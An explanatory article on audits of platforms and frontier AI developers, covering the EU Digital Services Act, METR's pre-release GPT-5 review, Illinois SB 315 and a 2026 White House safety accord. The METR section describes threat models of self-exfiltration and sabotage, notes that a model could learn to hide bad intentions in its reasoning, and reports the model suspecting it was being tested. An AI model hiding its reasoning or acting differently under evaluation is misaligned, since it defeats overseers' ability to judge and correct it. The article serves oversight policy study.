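The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors much stronger rights. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Most of the law concerns content and advertising, but it also regulates recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products people see.

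A platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. A 2023 supplement to the law, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436, adds a list of material that the platform has to hand over at the start. It includes:

- a description of the internal controls for each obligation
- the benchmarks that the platform uses to judge its own compliance
- explanations of the relevant algorithms, computer systems and data sources.

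The auditor must reach reasonable assurance on each obligation and give a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't examine something or reach an opinion on it, the report must explain why. Such an explanation resembles a disclaimer in financial auditing, and readers should look for these explanations before counting the positive conclusions.

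The meaning of a positive audit conclusion on a recommender system depends on the obligation. One article requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. An auditor can largely check this by comparing the text with the system's design. Another requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. An auditor can test this by giving two accounts very different histories, turning personalisation off, and comparing their feeds. The test only shows that the option worked that day, so the auditor needs the change records to check whether it worked all year.

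The hardest obligation is for platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors. The auditor has to judge whether the platform looked for the right risks, using benchmarks the platform supplies. A platform could therefore keep accurate records and meet its own benchmarks while running a harmful feed.

The European Commission, which supervises these platforms, has needed evidence beyond the annual reports. In January 2025, about two months after the first reports appeared, it asked X for internal documents on its recommender system and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve documents on any further changes until the end of the year.

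In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design, including its highly personalised recommendations, broke the law. One reason was that TikTok seemed to have disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night.

### METR's review of GPT-5

No law gave outside reviewers comparable access to the developers of the most advanced AI models in 2025, so reviewers had to negotiate it. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates such models, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It concluded that it was unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, by surviving and copying itself outside human control, or by sabotaging its developer.

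METR tested the model on long software tasks and also saw material that the public couldn't. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users see only in summary, and answered a list of questions about the model and its training. The training mattered because, if OpenAI had penalised bad intentions in the written reasoning, the model might have learned to hide them, making the reasoning much weaker evidence.

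Part of METR's argument depended on OpenAI's answers about its own work, which METR could not independently confirm. A company's statements about itself are the weakest kind of source in an audit. The model's reasoning also sometimes included suspicions that it was being tested, and occasionally mentioned METR by name. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed and approved its report before publication.

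METR's review of GPT-5 was close to the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels. It was also a development assessment, because the model wasn't yet in public use. METR could give a well-informed opinion on what the model could do, but it had no logs, incident files or monitoring results from the following months.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) raises a similar concern about Anthropic and questions whether its approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator that depends on a developer's permission has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh.

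### Illinois will require annual audits

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The House voted 110 to 0 for the law, SB 315, and the Senate voted 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Sources disagree about when the Illinois law takes effect. The law firm Cooley gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 for the law and a year later for the audit requirement. LegiScan also gives 2027 for the law. Developers of the most advanced models must be audited if their annual revenue is above $500 million. A company that crosses that threshold later gets 90 days before the requirement applies.

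Each year, according to Cooley, an independent auditor must:

- evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the law
- assess its internal controls and governance
- identify material deviations from the law's requirements
- recommend improvements where appropriate.

Many of the requirements cover what a developer does after releasing a model. The developer has to follow its own published safety framework, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. To check the incident reports, an auditor would also need internal alerts, staff messages and support tickets.

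The law doesn't define "internal controls", so one auditor might accept a written rule that engineers must review every alert, while another might check whether anyone reviewed a sample of 300 alerts. Both could say they had assessed the controls. The auditor has to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which should favour the second approach, but those standards come from fields with much clearer criteria.

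The developer also writes the framework that it must follow. An auditor can hardly find a breach of a promise to "monitor for misuse as appropriate", but can use the log to test a promise to investigate every high-severity alert within 24 hours. A company that makes precise promises runs a greater risk of a bad audit than one that makes vague ones. The auditor can counter this by listing in the report which promises were too vague to test.

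Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer chooses the redactions, and the public can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Freedom-of-information requests may not help, because the law exempts some of this material. But the attorney general can compare the published version with the original and seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

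The developer must also keep the full report. The next auditor can use it to see whether the developer fixed last year's problems, but can't recheck last year's conclusions from the report alone. If the first auditor reviewed a sample of 300 alerts and the developer then deleted the log, the next auditor can't repeat the test or check the alerts outside the sample. The auditor's working papers and the underlying logs need their own retention period, which the developer and auditor could set in their contract.

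### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California and Virginia have also passed laws on AI auditing this year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The Coalition, an advocacy group, testified in favour of stricter auditing rules and advised lawmakers on several of these bills.

California passed two laws on AI auditing and verification. SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups, which will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.

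Virginia does not yet require AI auditors to hold a licence. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing them and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

As the Coalition describes them, these laws cover who may audit, but not what a company has to show the auditor. Without the logs, a qualified auditor can do little more than an unqualified one. The Californian working groups could help by including a minimum list of records in their standards and requiring registered auditors to say when they didn't receive them.

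### Six companies must hire auditors by 31 December

The federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside assessments, and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

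The accord had no dates until the White House published the deadlines below on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| By the end of | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; take on an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls; try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

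There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Companies also have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have standards for the auditor to apply, which is awkward. An auditor could use January to comment on the standards, but shouldn't help write them and then judge the company against them.

Under the accord, each company will work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. An evaluator can measure a model's behaviour without reading the company's files, so a company could try to meet this commitment with a few weeks of outside testing. But testing the model alone wouldn't show whether staff respond to alerts.

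The phrase "as intended" also makes the company's own intention the standard. If a company intends its monitor to catch half of all hacking attempts and it does, the control operates as intended even though half the attempts get through. An auditor should therefore report how well a control works as well as whether it meets the company's aim.

The accord covers controls "during training and deployment", so the auditors would have grounds to ask for records from live systems. But neither the accord's published terms nor the December deadlines specify which records a company must keep or show, and neither requires the company to publish the results. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the "critical areas" the controls should monitor are still undefined and that missing a deadline carries no penalty.

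### Will the new auditors see enough?

Supporters of the accord see it as a first step. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's text also leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. If Congress does that, it will be able to draw on some experience of what the first auditors could and couldn't get.

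Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the commitment to outside assessment but says the lack of a definition of "auditor" is a critical gap. Two companies could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An audit firm might assess controls it helped a company design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and reports that state what the auditor excluded.

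Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter entry rules would probably bring it business, but the argument is sound. The EU has already dealt with part of the problem. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The six companies could adopt the same rule in their contracts this month.

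*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a jointly written report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives a more optimistic view of an approach that begins with the companies. Under California's SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that the disclosures will help lawmakers write better ones. But it also calls for California to strengthen its system of outside assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

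That argument works only if the disclosures can turn out to be wrong. Some New York employers disclosed impact ratios for several years, but the city learned little about those that disclosed nothing. Illinois's auditors should do better because the law applies to a small number of very large companies, which can't plausibly claim that they don't develop AI.

The companies' lawyers may limit what auditors see. Cooley expects audits to expose weaknesses early and increase confidence among customers and regulators, but it warns that the findings could become evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers confidential. This is ordinary advice, and some of those communications deserve protection, but if a company routes every incident investigation through its lawyers, the auditor may learn that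 an incident happened and very little about why.

An auditor has the most bargaining power before signing the contract. By 31 December, each of the six auditors could insist on a written list of records, starting with change histories, alerts and the decisions that followed them, and incident files, including near misses. The contract could also bar the company from deleting those records before the audit ends and let the auditor publish a list of anything the company withheld.
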